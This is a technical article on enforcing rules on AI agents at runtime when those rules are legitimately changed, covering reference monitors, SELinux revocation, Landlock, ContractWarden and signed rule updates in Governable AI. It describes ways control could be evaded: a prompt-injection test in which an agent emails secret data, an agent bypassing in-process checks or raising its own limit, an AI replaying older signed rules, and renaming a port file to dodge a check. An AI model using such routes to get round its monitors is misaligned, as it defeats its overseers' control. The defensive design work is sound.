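# Runtime enforcement of constraints on AI agents when the rules are legitimately changed

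## What a reference monitor does and what a change of rules asks of it

Runtime enforcement means checking a program's actions while it runs and stopping those that a set of rules forbids. Operating systems have long worked this way. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel, the protected core of the system, grants or refuses the request. Researchers and companies now apply the same idea to AI agents, which send messages, change databases and move money for the people and firms that run them. The rules for such an agent usually change over time. When a firm lowers a spending limit, withdraws a permission or corrects a mistake, the component that checks the agent's actions must apply the new rules. It must do so without letting the agent, or anyone else who lacks the authority, change them.

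### Agents, and why the check sits outside them

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out in steps that a language model chooses as it goes. The model acts through tools, such as database queries, web requests, email and code execution. An agent preparing a quarterly report might read customer records, query a financial database, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result. Another run of the same task may take different steps, and runs vary in length from a handful of steps to thousands, so a single check in advance cannot verify the agent's behaviour.

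A firm can write its limits into the agent's instructions, but an instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely. The firm can also build checks into the agent's code, but those checks run in the agent's process and under its authority, so an agent that can write and run code can in principle write code that bypasses them. Kaptein and colleagues also object that nobody can audit or update such checks independently of the agent, which matters when the rules change. Storing the rules separately avoids this problem. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for governing fleets of dissimilar agents, an operator installs a rule centrally and the check applies it to every matching action, with no change to any agent's code, model or prompt.

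Some measurements support placing the monitor outside the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent read a document containing hidden instructions to email top-secret data to an attacker. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak, it leaked in all five trials. With an external monitor, it never leaked, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with one small model are weak evidence. The paper's results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for such attacks, are stronger. Adding the monitor to a prompt-based defence cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

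### The reference monitor

The design behind these systems is half a century old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with a user who has legitimate access to a shared computer, can run any program on it and wishes to read what he should not. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. It must meet three requirements, and the report gives a reason for each:

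- The monitor must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to verification.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

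Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that switched this confinement off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

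A reference monitor for an AI agent checks tool calls instead of memory references. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends a proposed call, works out the state the call would lead to, and tests that state against the policy. It then either releases the call or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent. The protected program that carries out these checks is the enforcement kernel, and the constraints it applies are the rule set, or policy. Ensuring that every call goes through the kernel is harder than this cycle suggests, because an agent that runs code may call an outside service directly. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping passwords and keys from the agent. A separate connector holds them and must get the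 controller's permission before each consequential call.

That arrangement separates two jobs that NIST, the US standards institute, also defines separately. A policy decision point evaluates the rules and decides whether to grant access. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision when a request for a protected resource arrives. The two may be parts of one program or run on different machines, and their separation matters when the rules change, because new rules go to the decision point while the enforcement point may still hold an answer computed under the old ones. Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission already granted, has to reach those stored answers too. This problem arose inside a running kernel in the Flask and SELinux operating systems.

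### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would violate the policy. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of a safety property can be detected after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo it.

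"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file, and halt the program if it then tries to send a message. "Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property. The service may still arrive later, so there is never a step at which a violation is certain, and halting the program would not deliver the service. A monitor can therefore keep an agent from paying refunds above a limit but cannot make it pay the refunds that customers are owed. Later researchers showed that monitors that can suppress or insert actions can enforce somewhat more than Schneider's, which could only halt the program.

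A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce even all safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the user can still wait too long. Similarly, a kernel can block a payment before it is sent but cannot stop one that has already reached the bank.

Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two conditions on an enforceable policy. The sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complied, and nothing bad may happen at any point along a compliant run. A change of rules undermines the first condition.

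### Judging a run by more than one rule set

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent that may pay up to $500 without human consent. At 14:00 the owner lowers the limit to $200. A $350 refund that the enforcement kernel approved at 13:59 is still queued for the payment system.

Suppose the payment leaves at 14:02. The refund was within the limit at approval but above it at dispatch, so the list of the agent's actions is not enough to tell whether the agent complied. We also need to know which rules applied to each action. Let the successive rule sets be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This number is the policy version, which some systems call the epoch. Let *v*(*i*) be the version that governs the *i*-th action of a run. The run complies if, for every *i*, rule set *v*(*i*) permits action *i* given the actions before it. While the rules stay fixed, *v*(*i*) is always 1, but after a change somebody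 has to define *v*. For the refund, it could be the version in force when the agent proposed the payment, when the kernel approved it, when the payment left the queue or when the money arrived. Whether the agent complied may depend on which definition is used.

Several recent designs at least record which version of the rules was used. Kaptein and colleagues want the audit log to show which version was active at each step. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) attaches to each decision the time of evaluation and a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule set, so that an auditor who replays an old request gets the old rules, while a live request gets the current ones. It also distinguishes the date a rule becomes known from the date it takes effect. Such a log shows which rules the kernel used, but whether they were the right ones depends on a transition rule, which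 someone must write and can write badly. Bhadane and colleagues count it as a distinct failure when a transition assigns a piece of work to neither the old version nor the new, and their controller then pauses the action.

Schneider's treatment of access rights suggests another way to restore the missing information, by counting rule changes as steps of the run. His model keeps a table of who holds which right over which object. Adding or removing an entry is also a step, which only someone with a control right over the object can take. One fixed policy then covers both using and changing rights, and the theorem about safety properties applies to the whole policy. Schneider saw no value in forcing a distinction between changes to the security configuration and ordinary accesses, though he noted that others disagreed. For an AI agent there is a good case for the distinction, because the party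 that proposes accesses should never be the one that changes the configuration.

### Tightening and loosening

The direction of a rule change affects how much harm mistiming it can do. Let *P* be everything the old rules permit and *P′* everything the new ones permit. A tightening forbids something the old rules allowed and allows nothing new, so *P′* is a proper subset of *P*. A loosening allows something the old rules forbade, so *P′* contains at least one thing that is not in *P*. An edit that removes some permissions and adds others, such as one that lowers the refund limit but allows payment in gift cards, counts as a loosening.

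Schneider's analysis explains the difference in risk. A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces every looser one, because ruling out further runs never breaks a safety property. If the $200 limit takes hold five minutes early, the agent breaks neither rule set, although some customers wait for refunds that the shop still meant to pay. If it takes hold five minutes late, the agent pays out sums that the owner had forbidden. A rise from $200 back to $500 reverses the risks, because an early change lets the agent pay out too much and a late one only delays refunds. Stricter policies can also block legitimate work, and Schneider points to the extreme case of a policy that violates nothing because it permits no runs at all.

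The wording of an edit does not always show whether it tightens or loosens a policy. In the rule language of Palumbo and colleagues, a rule can deny a protected call unless an approval is on record. Adding another rule that widens what counts as an approval then loosens the policy, even though nothing has been deleted. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore suggest running past cases through a proposed rule set and inspecting which ones it would newly allow, deny or send to a human.

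A limit can also become stricter during a run without anyone editing the rules. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes sessions that accumulate the sensitivity of all the data an agent has touched, so each access can only add restrictions. The rule set stays the same while the history it applies to grows. An authorised change, by contrast, alters the rule set itself and is made by someone entitled to do so, through the prescribed procedure.

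### The path by which rules are written

The agent must not be able to write the rules, so someone else has to. Anderson gave that power to "an external authority" and said little more about it. Most work on agents does the same. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify the policy. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that would let an agent modify the policy, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues leave the protection of the rule store to conventional platform security. These assumptions are fair in papers about evaluating a given rule set, but they leave out everything a legitimate change passes through: the owner's account, the editing page, the approval procedure, the delivery to the kernel and the rule store.

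An attacker who controls any point on that route doesn't need to defeat the kernel. If the refund agent found the owner's password and raised its own limit to $50,000, the kernel would still check every payment correctly, but against the wrong limit. Anderson's argument about programs exempt from checking extends to this case. Anything that can change the rules is part of the security mechanism, so it too should be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. That standard is hard to meet for a web page with logins, roles and a database behind it. A designer could avoid the problem by making the rules permanent, but then the shop couldn't lower its limit when refunds start going to fraudsters.

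### Four questions about the refund

In the example the owner may change the rules, but the shop might reasonably let a shift supervisor lower the limit alone and require two people to raise it, since only a raise permits new payments. This works only if the kernel, or something equally well protected, can determine whether a change tightens or loosens the limit.

The new limit reaches the kernel as a file or a message, and the kernel must check that it came from an authorized sender and that no newer version exists. A digital signature proves only the origin. An attacker who cannot forge a signature might still present last week's signed $500 rule set as current (a rollback attack) or block the $200 version from arriving (a freeze attack). Both attacks are known from software update systems.

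Kaptein and colleagues state that policy changes apply to all agents immediately, which is plausible when a single kernel reads a single store. If several kernels hold copies of the rules, one may switch to the new rules at 14:00 and another at 14:03, so two customers who request a $300 refund at 14:01 can get different answers. A kernel that has lost contact with the store cannot determine whether its copy is current. It can fail closed, that is, refuse actions whose check it cannot complete, and Kaptein and colleagues regard this as the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. The shop would then issue no refunds until the connection returned.

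The $350 was approved under rules that have since changed, so the approval is now a stale permission. Bhadane and colleagues handle stale permissions by separating the approval, a record that someone agreed, from the allowance, the controller's current permission to proceed. A relevant change cancels the allowance but leaves the approval on record. The connector checks the allowance immediately before it acts, and the system must process the check and the action together so that nothing can change between them. In their scripted replay of 42 cases, 15 approvals became invalid after they were given. The controller held 14 of the resulting actions and had to compensate for one that had already gone through. As they acknowledge, the replay illustrates the specified behaviour but is not evidence that the controller is effective in use.

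Under this design, the kernel would stop the $350 refund at 14:02. The owner may not want that, because the shop may have told the customer at 13:59 that the money was coming. Honouring refunds approved before the change would also be a defensible policy. The new rule set needs a provision for these refunds, because otherwise the outcome depends on where in the payment process the programmer placed the check.

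## Flask and SELinux: changing the rules of a running operating system

Unix computers have a problem similar to that of the refund that the kernel approves at 13:59 and the bank receives at 14:02. When a program asks to open a file for writing, the operating system checks whether the rules permit it. If they do, the system gives the program a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, and records that this descriptor allows writing. On later writes, the system checks only that record. If the administrator then withdraws the program's right to write to the file, the system will refuse the program's next attempt to open it for writing, but will keep accepting writes through the descriptor the program already holds.

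*The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) calls such a record a migrated permission, because the permission has moved out of the rules and into another part of the system. A permission can also migrate into the page tables that control which memory a program may access, an open connection between two programs, or a half-finished operation. Flask was a research operating system from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the University of Utah and a security company. Its designers wanted it to support many different policies and to change them while running. When a permission was revoked, they required the system to stop providing the service, wherever the permission had gone, until someone granted it again.

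They argue that a layer that only intercepts requests cannot meet this standard, because it can act only when a request passes through it. The argument also applies to monitors of AI agents. If an approved tool call returns a download link that works for a week, a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot cancel the link when the rules change.

### The security server, the object managers and the cache

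Flask's policy decision point is the security server, which holds the policy. Its enforcement points are the object managers, the parts of the system that provide files, network connections, processes and memory. Every program and object carries a label, which the policy refers to. When a program tries to modify a file, the file server sends the security server both labels and the permission needed, and receives a decision.

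Asking the security server for a ruling at every check would be slow. On a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, Spencer and colleagues timed the shortest exchange of messages between two programs. It took 13.5 microseconds without Flask's checks and 82.5 when the security server had to compute a ruling. Each object manager therefore stores past rulings in an access vector cache. When the ruling was already cached, the exchange took at most 14.4 microseconds. In a test that compiled a small application five times, the object managers made 681,335 checks and referred only 39 of them to the security server.

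Nearly every check thus relies on a stored ruling, and a change of rules has to reach all of these copies.

The security server must apply the policy to anyone who calls its interface for changing that policy. The architecture does not cover the administrator's tools or the database that stores the rules, so each installation has to protect them itself.

### A policy change, step by step

A change of policy in Flask takes three steps:

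1. The security server notifies every object manager that may have received any part of the policy that has changed.
2. Each object manager updates its own state. It first corrects its cache, then runs the routines it has registered for withdrawing migrated permissions.
3. Each object manager reports to the security server that it has finished.

Suppose a program has a payroll file open for writing when the administrator withdraws the permission. The file server receives the notice and deletes the cached ruling, so the next check will fail. But a write through the open descriptor doesn't trigger a check. The file server must also go through its open files, recompute the permission stored with each, and remove the right to write to the payroll file.

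A write that has already passed its check may be in progress at that moment. The file server can abort it with an error, restart it and check it again, or let it finish. Letting it finish is safe only if nothing can delay it indefinitely. Otherwise a program could start an operation that never ends and so keep a permission that the administrator has revoked.

Spencer and colleagues set two requirements. Once a change is complete, no object manager may perform an operation that needs a revoked permission, unless a later change restores that permission. Each object manager must also complete the change promptly, and untrusted programs must not be able to delay it. Prompt completion also depends on the kernel delivering the messages in time and the scheduler giving the object managers processor time.

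The reports in the third step matter when changes have to happen in a particular order. Suppose the policy lets a program read secret files or use the network, but not both, and the administrator wants to switch it from the files to the network. If the network server applied its part of the change before the file server did, the program could briefly do both. The security server can prevent this by revoking access to the files and waiting for the file server's report before granting access to the network.

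The switch is still not instantaneous. In the notation used for the refund, *v*(*i*) is the old version for every action before the first notice and the new version for every action after the last report. In between, the version depends on which object manager handles the action. The protocol gives the security server confirmation, when the last report arrives, that the old version no longer governs any action.

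Messages can also arrive out of order. Suppose the file server requests a decision and the security server grants permission, but the policy changes while the reply is in transit. If the notice of the change arrives first, the file server clears its cache and then stores the outdated grant in it. Flask handles this with sequence numbers, which serve as policy versions. If the grant has a lower number than the notice, the file server can detect that the grant is out of date and request a new decision.

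A permission can also become stale because the facts change while the policy stays the same. For instance, an administrator may relabel a file that now holds confidential data, and a program that opened it under the old label may no longer be entitled to it. After the relabeling, Flask's file server recomputes the permissions of every program that has the file open.

### What Flask implemented and measured

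The prototype only partly met these requirements. Spencer and colleagues implemented the protocol, and the microkernel, the small core that handles memory and communication, could withdraw every permission that had migrated into it. Withdrawal was easier in the microkernel than elsewhere because each kernel operation is indivisible or breaks into indivisible stages, so a check and the service it controls can form a single step. The file server could withdraw permissions stored with open files, but it could not interrupt an operation in progress. The prototype did not yet support atomic policy changes outside the microkernel.

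The measurements also cover only the microkernel. Spencer and colleagues timed its slowest kind of revocation, which cuts connections between programs. It took 1.55 milliseconds with one connection and 1.65 with sixteen. Almost all of that time was spent stopping every thread in the system so that the kernel could examine them safely. The whole operation takes roughly as long as sending a hundred short messages, which matters little if rules change a few times a day. Spencer and colleagues expected changes to be rare because people outside the system usually prompt them. That may not hold for a firm whose agents gain and lose permissions with every task.

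### SELinux: checking again at each use

The NSA then built the Flask architecture into Linux and released the result as Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, by Loscocco and Smalley, describes a version in which the security server and the main object managers are part of the kernel. This version keeps the cache, the sequence numbers and the final confirmation.

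SELinux, however, checks the permission again whenever a program reads or writes an open file or sends something over an established connection, rather than searching for descriptors when the policy changes. A program that has lost a permission is therefore refused the next time it tries to use it. Smalley explains in *Revocation Support* (SELinux Mailing List, 2006) that the kernel also checks descriptors when one program passes them to another on the same machine, and when a process starts running a program under a different label.

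A Linux developer found overheads of 70 to 90% on ARM processors and traced them to repeating the permission check at every read and write. The developer's patch, archived at linuxlists.cc, skips the check unless the program's label, the file's label or the policy has changed since the program opened the file. In the kernel code from a later change by Gruenbacher, the kernel stores the policy's sequence number with each open file and compares it with the current number at each read or write to detect approvals that may be stale. If the number and both labels match, the earlier approval stands. Otherwise the kernel checks the permission again.

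Some parts of the kernel keep their own copies of policy information and must still be notified explicitly when the policy changes. When SELinux resets its cache, the Linux kernel also clears separate caches for network interfaces, network addresses and ports, and notifies other kernel components of the change.

Checking at each use works only if each use involves the kernel. But a program can map a file into its memory and then read and write the contents with ordinary processor instructions, which trigger no check. In the version that Loscocco and Smalley describe, SELinux withdrew mapped pages when someone relabelled the file, but not when the policy changed. A patch by Smalley (2017) added a separate permission for mapping a file, so policy authors can now forbid mapping for files whose permissions they may need to withdraw. This blocks new mappings, but a program that already has one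 can continue to use it.

A new policy may also remove a label. SELinux then denies all further access by programs with that label and to files with that label. It fails closed, which is safe but can be disruptive. Loscocco and Smalley had not yet built a way to automatically give such files a label that administrators can access, so a mistake in a policy file could make data inaccessible.

### Landlock: limits that a process can only tighten

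Much of this machinery exists because someone outside a running program can tighten or loosen its rules. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, only lets a program tighten its own rules. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the kernel's documentation, explains how any program can restrict its own access to files, network ports and some other resources without special privileges. The program gives the kernel a list of permitted actions to enforce. Each further list adds a layer, and the kernel allows an action only if every layer permits it, so a new layer can remove permissions but never add them. Nobody can remove a layer, and any process that the program starts inherits them all.

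Landlock therefore doesn't have to check who is allowed to change the rules. A hijacked agent that called it could only restrict itself further. Landlock also doesn't need a protocol for withdrawing permissions from a running program, because no outside party changes that program's rules.

Open files are still a problem when the rules tighten, because Landlock does not restrict files that a program opened beforehand. The program therefore has to apply its limits before it opens anything sensitive. Two descriptors for the same file can carry different rights if the program opened one before the restriction and the other after it. Before version 8 of the Landlock interface, a restriction also covered only the thread that requested it and that thread's later children, not the program's other threads. Newer kernels can apply a restriction to all of a program's threads at once, but the program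 has to request this.

Landlock cannot loosen the restrictions on a running agent, even when the change is legitimate. If the refund agent needs a folder that its limits leave out, the shop's owner has to stop it and start a new one with a corrected list, from a program that is not under the old restriction. The agent loses whatever it held in memory. That is acceptable for a task of a few minutes, but an agent that runs for weeks would need a restart for every such correction.

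### ContractWarden: changeable rules and permanent markings

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, combine the two approaches in a monitor for AI agents. People can change its rules while an agent runs, but the restrictions an agent picks up from the data it reads can only accumulate. The monitor works inside the Linux kernel as a set of eBPF programs, small programs that the kernel verifies before it loads them. A contract gives each file or directory on a declared list one of three settings:

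- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks opening, creating, shortening, deleting and renaming.
- `no_egress` lets the agent use the file locally, but an agent that has opened it may no longer send data over the network.

A language model may propose the settings, but a person must confirm every one. The launcher then creates the agent's process in a blocked state. A privileged service installs the contract and reads it back to check that it is in place, and then the launcher lets the process run. If any step fails, the process stays blocked.

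To enforce `no_egress`, the kernel attaches a marking, *S*(*x*) = ⟨*L*(*x*), *E*(*x*)⟩, to each process or file *x* involved. *L* records which tasks have influenced *x*, and *E* is 1 if *x* carries the network ban and 0 otherwise. When a process reads a file, the kernel combines the file's marking into the process's by taking the logical "or" of each part. When a process can write to a file, the kernel combines the process's marking into the file's in the same way. *E* can therefore change from 0 to 1 but never back. If an agent reads a restricted customer list and copies it into a scratch file, the scratch file carries the ban too, and so does any monitored program that later reads it.

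The kernel checks *E* when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and when it sends. The check on sending catches stale permissions. If an agent opens a connection and then reads the customer list, a check only at connection time would let the data out. ContractWarden stops the next send on the existing connection, much as SELinux stops the next write to an open file.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. In one test, a process sent data successfully, then read a restricted file, and its next send on the same connection failed. However, the tests follow from the designers' own threat model, and the system has not yet been tested on realistic agent workloads. In benchmarks that almost exclusively opened and read files, the monitor added 12 to 13% to the running time on a virtual machine and 36 to 62% on a faster physical machine. ActPlane,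 the most similar earlier system, added 33 to 61% on the virtual machine and 137 to 179% on the physical one.

One of the 19 tests changed the rules during a run. A new rule took effect, and a deleted rule stopped applying to later accesses, but a process that had already acquired the network ban kept it. Suppose the shop's owner sets the price list to `no_egress` by mistake and corrects it an hour later. A refund agent that opened the price list during that hour still cannot reach the payment service. Restarting the agent may not help, because the files it wrote also carry the ban, and the new agent acquires it on opening them. Cui and colleagues made the markings permanent so that an agent cannot clear its own. They suggest that a trusted procedure outside the agent's control should lift a ban, but they have not built one.

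Tightening the rules leaves a different gap. ContractWarden marks a process when it opens a file under a `no_egress` rule. If the owner adds the rule after the agent has read the file, nothing in the design marks the agent retroactively. The kernel also decides whether to allow access to an ordinary file when a process opens it, so a file that is already open when its setting becomes `deny` probably stays readable, as on Unix. The descriptions of the 19 tests mention neither case. Rechecking access at each read, as SELinux does, would block further reads of the open file. Marking an agent that has already read the data would require a record of which files each process has opened.

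ContractWarden gives each running task one of 64 positions in *L*, and that position can remain marked on files the task touched even after the task ends. A later task that receives the same position could then be mistaken for the earlier one. Cui and colleagues therefore require the system to add a generation number, track every remaining marking or retire the position for good.

Finally, a contract change that affects several files does not take effect all at once. ContractWarden handles one update at a time and restores the old settings if the update fails, but a check that runs during an update can use new settings for some files and old ones for others. If the owner swaps which of two files the agent may read, the agent might briefly be able to read both. Cui and colleagues propose preparing the new settings in a second table and switching to it by changing a single entry. Each check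 could then use one complete version of the contract, but the markings from earlier versions would remain.

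## Governable AI: rules signed offline and checked outside the AI

Flask's designers left each installation to protect the tools administrators use to edit the rules. Governable AI, a framework proposed in August 2025, focuses on that protection. New rules take effect only if the right people have signed them on an offline machine, with keys stored in hardware. Its designers want the limits to hold even against an AI that is far more capable than people and is trying to escape them. Their main example is a self-driving car.

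### The module between the AI and the steering

The AI runs on one device in the car and sends its commands to another. On the second device, a program called the rule enforcement module serves as the framework's enforcement kernel. It checks each command against the rules and the state of the car, such as its speed. Only this module can access the actuators, the parts that steer, brake and accelerate.

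The module can correct a command as well as reject it. One of the designers' sample rules limits the steering angle according to the car's speed. If the AI orders 30 degrees when the limit is 10, the module sends 10 to the steering. The monitors that Schneider studied could only halt the program, and halting a car on a motorway can be as dangerous as the forbidden command. If the AI sends no command, the module treats that as a command to do nothing, which a rule could replace with braking when there is an obstacle ahead.

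Engineers write the module's rule engine and its interpreter, which translates rules from a nearly natural language into a form the engine can execute. The rules are data. In the driving example, transport specialists draft them and a government agency approves them. The designers argue that this separation lets policymakers change the rules without engineers, and lets engineers verify one engine and reuse it in many fields.

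To make verification feasible, the designers forbid recursion and randomness in the rules, and the decision logic changes no stored data. This also simplifies changing the rules, because nothing from the old rules needs to survive once the module has loaded the new ones, unlike in ContractWarden, where markings from an old contract outlive it. If the module switches rules between two commands, *v*(*i*) is the version loaded when it checks command *i*. Because the decision logic can't record past events, a rule that depends on them, such as a daily cap on refunds, works only if another trusted component keeps the total and supplies it.

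The designers propose existing products such as Drools for the engine. Drools runs on Java, so anyone verifying the module would also have to verify the Java runtime, whereas Anderson's third requirement calls for something much smaller.

### Digital signatures and measured boot

A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer gives out. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can produce it. According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the file since signing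 and identifies who controlled the file when it was signed.

The check is worthless if an attacker can replace the program that performs it. The framework therefore uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) describes how the computer measures each component, such as the boot loader or the core of the operating system, by computing its hash before running it. The results go into the chip's registers. A program cannot write to a register directly. It can only submit a new measurement *m*, and the chip then replaces the register's value *r* with

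*r′* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Since this operation is the only way to change the register, as Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design* points out, a modified boot loader cannot erase the record of itself.

Measured boot only records which software ran. Secure boot prevents modified software from running by having each startup step check the signatures of the steps that follow, as Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ* explains. The Governable AI prototype adds a Linux feature that refuses to open or run a protected file whose signature does not match. The operating system can therefore check the module that checks the rules.

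### Signing and loading new rules

Suppose the traffic authority wants to lower the maximum steering angle. The framework prescribes the following procedure:

1. An official plugs a USB key into an offline signing terminal. A chip in the USB key generated the private key and never releases it.
2. The terminal computes the hash of the new rules and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip signs the hash with the private key and returns the signature.
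4. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the car over any available channel.
5. The module computes the hash of the rules it has received and checks the signature with the public key built into it.
6. If the signature fits, the module may load the rules. Otherwise it rejects them.

The channel in the fourth step needs no protection against alteration, because the module would detect any change. The signing terminals can stay switched off between uses, so an attacker on the network has little opportunity to reach them.

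The framework can also require signatures from any *M* of *N* authorised people. With *M* = 3 and *N* = 5, a thief would need to steal three keys. The designers suggest this for decisions such as a parliamentary majority vote. The arithmetic of such quorums matters in Aegis, a later system that lets a quorum amend sealed rules.

The module developer's key matters even more than the policymakers' keys, because the developer signs the module, which contains the public key for checking rules. If someone steals a policymaker's private key, the authority cannot cancel it by issuing new rules, so the developer has to sign a new module with a different public key. Anyone with the developer's key could also sign a module that accepts an outsider's rules, yet the designers propose *M*-of-*N* signing only for the rules.

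The procedure ends when the module loads the rules and has no step for recalling commands the module has already released. This matters little for a car that constantly receives new steering commands. But a refund agent's payment may sit in a queue for hours, and under this procedure the $350 approved at 13:59 would still go out.

### What the proof assumes and covers

The designers assume that the AI and the controlled equipment run on physically separate devices. They also assume that attacks come only through software, not through physical tampering such as wiring the AI directly to the steering, and that people can write rules that cover known and foreseeable risks.

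They then list nine ways in which the system might fail and trace most of them to the trusted hardware. For example, the AI would have to compromise the operating system to reach the actuators directly, and they argue that the TPM prevents this. This argument is incomplete, because measuring and checking software before it runs shows that nobody has modified it, but an attacker can still exploit a bug in unmodified software. The prototype runs on Linux, which is far larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to verify.

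The formal proof concerns loading. Let *C* be the set of possible commands, *S* the set of states of the car and *R* the set of possible rule sets. The function rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) gives the command that the module sends when the AI orders *c* in state *s* under rules *q*. The proof assumes that an adequate rule set exists:

There is a *q* in *R* such that, for every *c* in *C* and *s* in *S*, rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) is acceptable in state *s*.

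It also assumes that the module computes this function correctly, that each public key matches one private key, that checking a signature reverses signing, and that no two files have the same hash. If the signature on the module is valid, the car has loaded the module its developer signed. If the signature on the rules is also valid, that module has loaded *q*, so every command the module sends is acceptable.

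The derivation is short, and most of its possible failures are in its assumptions. The last assumption, that different files have different hashes, is only approximately true because hashes have a fixed length and files do not, but finding two files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. Unlimited computing power would break the signature methods the designers list (RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA), as would a sufficiently large quantum computer, although the designers describe the cryptography as unbreakable even for an infinitely intelligent adversary.

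### Old rules with valid signatures

The proof covers a single signed rule set, which causes trouble when the rules change. Let Σ be the set of all rule sets the policymakers have ever signed. A successful check shows that the loaded rules belong to Σ. While Σ contains only *q*, the loaded rules must be *q*. Once the policymakers sign a replacement, Σ contains both versions, and the old one still passes the signature check. The proof would then need every rule set in Σ to remain adequate forever, but policymakers often change rules because the old ones turned out to be inadequate.

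The designers do mention a defence, in which the prototype's module checks both the version number and the signature of a rule update before applying it. They do not say what the module compares the number with or where it stores the last number it accepted. The version number appears in neither the signing procedure nor the proof, and the analysis of attacks on rule files covers tampering but not the replay of an old file.

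A version number can stop a rollback attack only if the signature covers it. Otherwise, an attacker could relabel version 1 as version 3. The module must also reject any version numbered no higher than the last one it accepted, and store that last number where restoring an old copy of the disk cannot reset it. Hardware can provide such storage. Trusted Firmware-A, a package of startup software, checks whether firmware is up to date by reading counters that survive a loss of power. Microsoft requires PC makers to sign firmware and, as a separate requirement, to prevent a return to older versions.

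In a car, the attacker might be the AI itself. The designers say the module sorts incoming messages into rule updates and ordinary commands, which suggests that both arrive by the same route. If so, an AI that had kept a copy of an older, looser rule set could submit it as an update, and only the version check would stop it.

A version check does not prevent a freeze attack, so the car continues under the old rules. The Update Framework addresses the problem of delivering rules that are both signed and current.

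Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a stricter approach to stale rules for AI agents in hospitals. The enforcer must confirm its policy at regular intervals (every 60 seconds in the main example) and blocks all actions if it cannot. Sharma calculates that agents making 500,000 recommendations an hour could issue about 8,194 under outdated rules within one interval. If new rules arrive while an agent is writing out an action, the enforcer waits until that action ends before switching. These figures come from the design, and Sharma has not yet measured the system's speed on real hardware.

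Sharma acknowledges that anyone who can cut the network can halt the agents. Halting is worse for a car, which might stop in the middle of a long tunnel if it refused every command after a minute without a connection. When the connection is lost, a driving system needs a separate, cautious rule set that lets the car keep moving slowly and pull over.

### The experiments

The main experiment tested whether the module helps an AI reach its goal while following a fixed rule. The designers had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plan routes across square grids in which only some cells were road. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times. With the module, the model succeeded in every test. Without the module, it succeeded in 90% of tests on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7.

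When the model proposed leaving the road, the module returned an explanation and the model tried again until its next step was legal. The improvement depended on these retries, since blocking wrong moves alone would never get the car to its destination. The experiment therefore supports giving an agent feedback and another attempt. It provides little evidence about an AI that is trying to defeat the module, because the model's errors were ordinary planning mistakes.

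Three further demonstrations covered the module's protection. The designers first showed how to sign the module's program file with a key held in a hardware chip. When they altered the signed module, Linux blocked it from running. When they altered the rule file, Linux blocked it from being opened. An old rule file with its original signature would have passed the same check.

In the last demonstration, a small program in the Linux kernel let only the enforcement module open the actuators' port and blocked a process that simulated a malicious AI. The published code identifies the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights could probably bypass the check by creating a second file for the same port under a different name.

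None of the experiments applied a rule update while the system was running. The designers list a full specification of the update protocol as future work, along with an extension to systems spread over several machines.

### Writing the rules and guarding the keys

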